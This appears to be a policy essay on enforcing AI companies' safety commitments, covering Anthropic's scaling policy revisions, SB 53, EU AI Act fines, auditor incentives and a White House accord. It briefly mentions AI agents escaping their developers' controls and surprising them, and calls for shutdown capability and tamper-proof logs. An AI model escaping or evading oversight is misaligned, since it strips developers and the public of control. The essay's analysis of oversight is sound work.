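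Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund were fairly positive about the change. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why, and that the last option was the most honest.

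They are probably right about that choice, but it does not explain why Anthropic replaced the pledge with so few firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest two that would have been a small burden: a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, and mandatory board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to tighten security around the weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced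 models. The difference matters because a company can stop releasing models while its staff continue to train and use new ones.

The six-week delay slightly weakens the argument from competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in February that no company could slow down without help from regulators. But six weeks sets a company back far less than an open-ended pause, and a voluntary delay is no substitute for a pledge. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it is equally free to continue.

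### What a company must disclose about a change

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to log the differences and to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists old goals from the company's safety roadmap with their original wording and target dates, so readers can see whether Anthropic met a goal or made it easier.

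SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. That passage does not require advance notice or set a standard for judging the justification.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to drop its promise of outside testing, releases a model without that testing on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Customers would have used the model for 26 days before learning that the company had dropped the promise. The Attorney General could argue that the old framework was still in force, or that leaving it on the website misled people, but the company could plausibly argue otherwise.

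A company can avoid this problem by adding a clause to its policy: "We will announce any weaker commitment 60 days before it takes effect, and the old version will continue to apply to models already in training."

### The means of enforcement

| Means | Who can act | What they must prove | Use by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fines | California's Attorney General | The company broke its framework, failed to publish or report something the law requires, or made a materially false or misleading statement | Untested in the suit against OpenAI, which relies on other laws |
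| EU fines | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act, or a failure to cooperate with the Commission | Requests for information |
| Illinois audits | An auditor | Depends on what the law asks the audit to cover | Begin in 2028 |
| Contracts | A customer or partner | The promise was a term of the contract and the company broke it | No prominent case |
| Investor lawsuits | Shareholders | A false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that mattered to investors and cost them money | No prominent case over a safety policy |
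| Public pressure | Anyone | Nothing | Protests, resignations and open letters |

In California, only the Attorney General can seek these fines. Members of the public cannot sue a company for breaking SB 53, although employees covered by its whistleblower protections can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review. The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and also bans large ones from making such claims about their compliance with their own framework. The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so the state may need internal documents to show that managers knew a statement was false or misleading.

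The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incorrect information or refusing access to a model. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

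For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the two maximum fines are very different:

SB 53, one violation: $1 million, or about 13 minutes of revenue

AI Act: 3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

A company would need to commit 1,200 violations of SB 53 to face the same total. SB 53 mostly holds a company to what it chose to write in its policy, whereas the AI Act imposes duties, such as adequate cybersecurity, that a company cannot remove by editing that policy. But the Commission's case is harder to prove, because it must show that the company's security was inadequate, while California might only have to show that the company skipped a test it had promised.

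Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. Anyone relying on one needs to know whether the auditor checked only that the company followed its framework or also judged whether the framework was good enough, because a company can pass a compliance audit by following a weak policy.

Contracts could do more to hold companies to their safety policies than they do now. A government department buying access to a model could make the developer's safety policy, as it stands at signing, a term of the contract. If the developer later changed its policy, it would still have to follow the signed version for that customer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy, which may prevent deals that contradict the policy but gives customers no right to enforce it.

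Investors gained a more direct role when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% after Anthropic announced its delay. This is slight evidence that investors will tolerate caution, though companies often blame commercial pressure for weak safety policies. The evidence covers only one morning, when rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

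Public pressure is the only way of holding a company to its policy that requires no proof, so it is quick but unreliable. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei has since proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, though Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days. Nolan presents the proposal as a response to some of the critics' concerns.

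### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (signed text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to show, how it will choose among them and when it will withdraw the status. Grounds for withdrawal include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

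AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said an earlier version, from 2025, was meant to ensure that reliable auditors would be available if a later law required audits.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly allows companies to develop and deploy AI without using a verification organisation, and the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). If someone sues a developer over harm, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

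An early version of the bill offered developers much more. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators were sensible to drop this presumption, because it would have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, but dropping it also removed the best commercial reason to get a certificate.

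The advisers whose recommendations Newsom released on 18 November want to close this gap by making independent testing compulsory. The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and outsiders would test models throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News). The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters.

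### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under SB 813, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. The fee must be at a reasonable market rate and cannot depend on the result. This rule prevents the developer from paying more for a favorable report, but a verifier that wants to be rehired still has a reason to avoid a harsh one. For example, if a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years, a harsh report in the first year puts $8 million of future fees at risk.

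Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. His account is persuasive because he was describing a weakness in his own organisation's position.

Newsom's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Developers could still pay, but an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last client. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations can do the work. If only three or four can test a frontier model, the state will keep pairing the same auditors and companies, whatever method it uses. State officials could also favour an auditor for political reasons, so the assignment rules should be public.

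Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, in April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic). This is better than letting the managers who wrote the report pick its reviewer, but the company still decides how much power the trust has.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

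The accord covers six of the most important companies at once, including Meta and xAI, which have generally published less than Anthropic and OpenAI. California's proposals would take months to become law and would probably face a legal challenge. But a signatory could ignore the accord and face only criticism, or appoint a friendly auditor and say it had complied. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, a state might be able to sue it for misleading them, much as California is suing OpenAI over other safety claims.

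Amodei signed the accord but evidently does not consider it sufficient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development.

### Three positions on how much to require

Supporters of light disclosure rules want companies to explain how they manage severe risks, without the state telling them how to do it. SB 53 began with this approach, and a California Assembly analysis of a 2025 version described it as a "light-touch" bill that prescribed no particular standards. The best argument for this position is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, so companies should try different ones in public. Anthropic's thresholds support this argument, because its own experts wrote them and within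 two and a half years the company found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. If a legislature had put those thresholds into law in 2023, they would have been much harder to correct.

Supporters of independent verification accept that companies should design their own safeguards, but want someone else to check the results. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, takes this approach. A state can check whether a company did what it claimed without knowing the best way to secure a model. Verification also makes disclosure more useful, because readers can give more weight to a claim that a competent outsider has tested. The events of 2026 strengthened this case. MLex (2026) observed in September that policymakers increasingly do not want a company to evaluate itself if its own agents can surprise it.

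The strongest argument for standards set by the state comes from Anthropic's explanation of why it dropped its pledge. If stopping would put a careful developer at a disadvantage because its rivals would continue, disclosure and verification do not solve the problem. The rivals can honestly disclose that they are continuing, and an auditor can only confirm it. A rule that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation, which Amodei has since begun to do.

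### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether governments can write sound standards yet. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because auditors had no objective standards, and warned that a registry would encourage audits of doubtful quality. Anthropic likewise says the science of evaluation does not yet provide definitive answers about dangerous capabilities.

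These are good reasons not to write detailed capability thresholds into law, but many useful rules do not depend on measuring capability. A state could already require developers to keep activity logs where their models cannot alter them, to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and to prove they can shut a model down. Officials can check compliance with each of these rules without determining how dangerous the model is.

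People also disagree about whether companies will publish information that harms them, though companies sometimes do. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation methods out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Admitting such small failures does a company little harm. The record was worse when more was at stake. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did, and California alleges that OpenAI has published only about a third of its agents' escapes. Voluntary disclosure therefore seems reliable for minor failures but much less so for serious ones, which supports at least some outside checking.

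The hardest disagreement is about whether strict duties make companies less candid. The incentive that Williams and Freund describe, under which Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, would exist under a law as well. Suppose that declaring a crossing costs a company *C* in delays and extra security. If it hides the crossing, it has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a fine *F*. Considering money alone, honesty pays only if

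*p* × *F* > *C*

If *C* is $200 million and the fine is SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation, hiding the crossing is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. With a fine of $1.2 billion, disclosing it is cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds about 17%. Companies also care about their reputation and other lawsuits, so the real incentives are less stark.

The calculation suggests that strict duties are risky when fines are small and nobody is checking, because they make honesty more expensive for a company without increasing the penalty it can expect for concealment. A legislature that adds expensive duties should therefore also increase the penalty for hiding a problem and give outsiders enough access to discover it.
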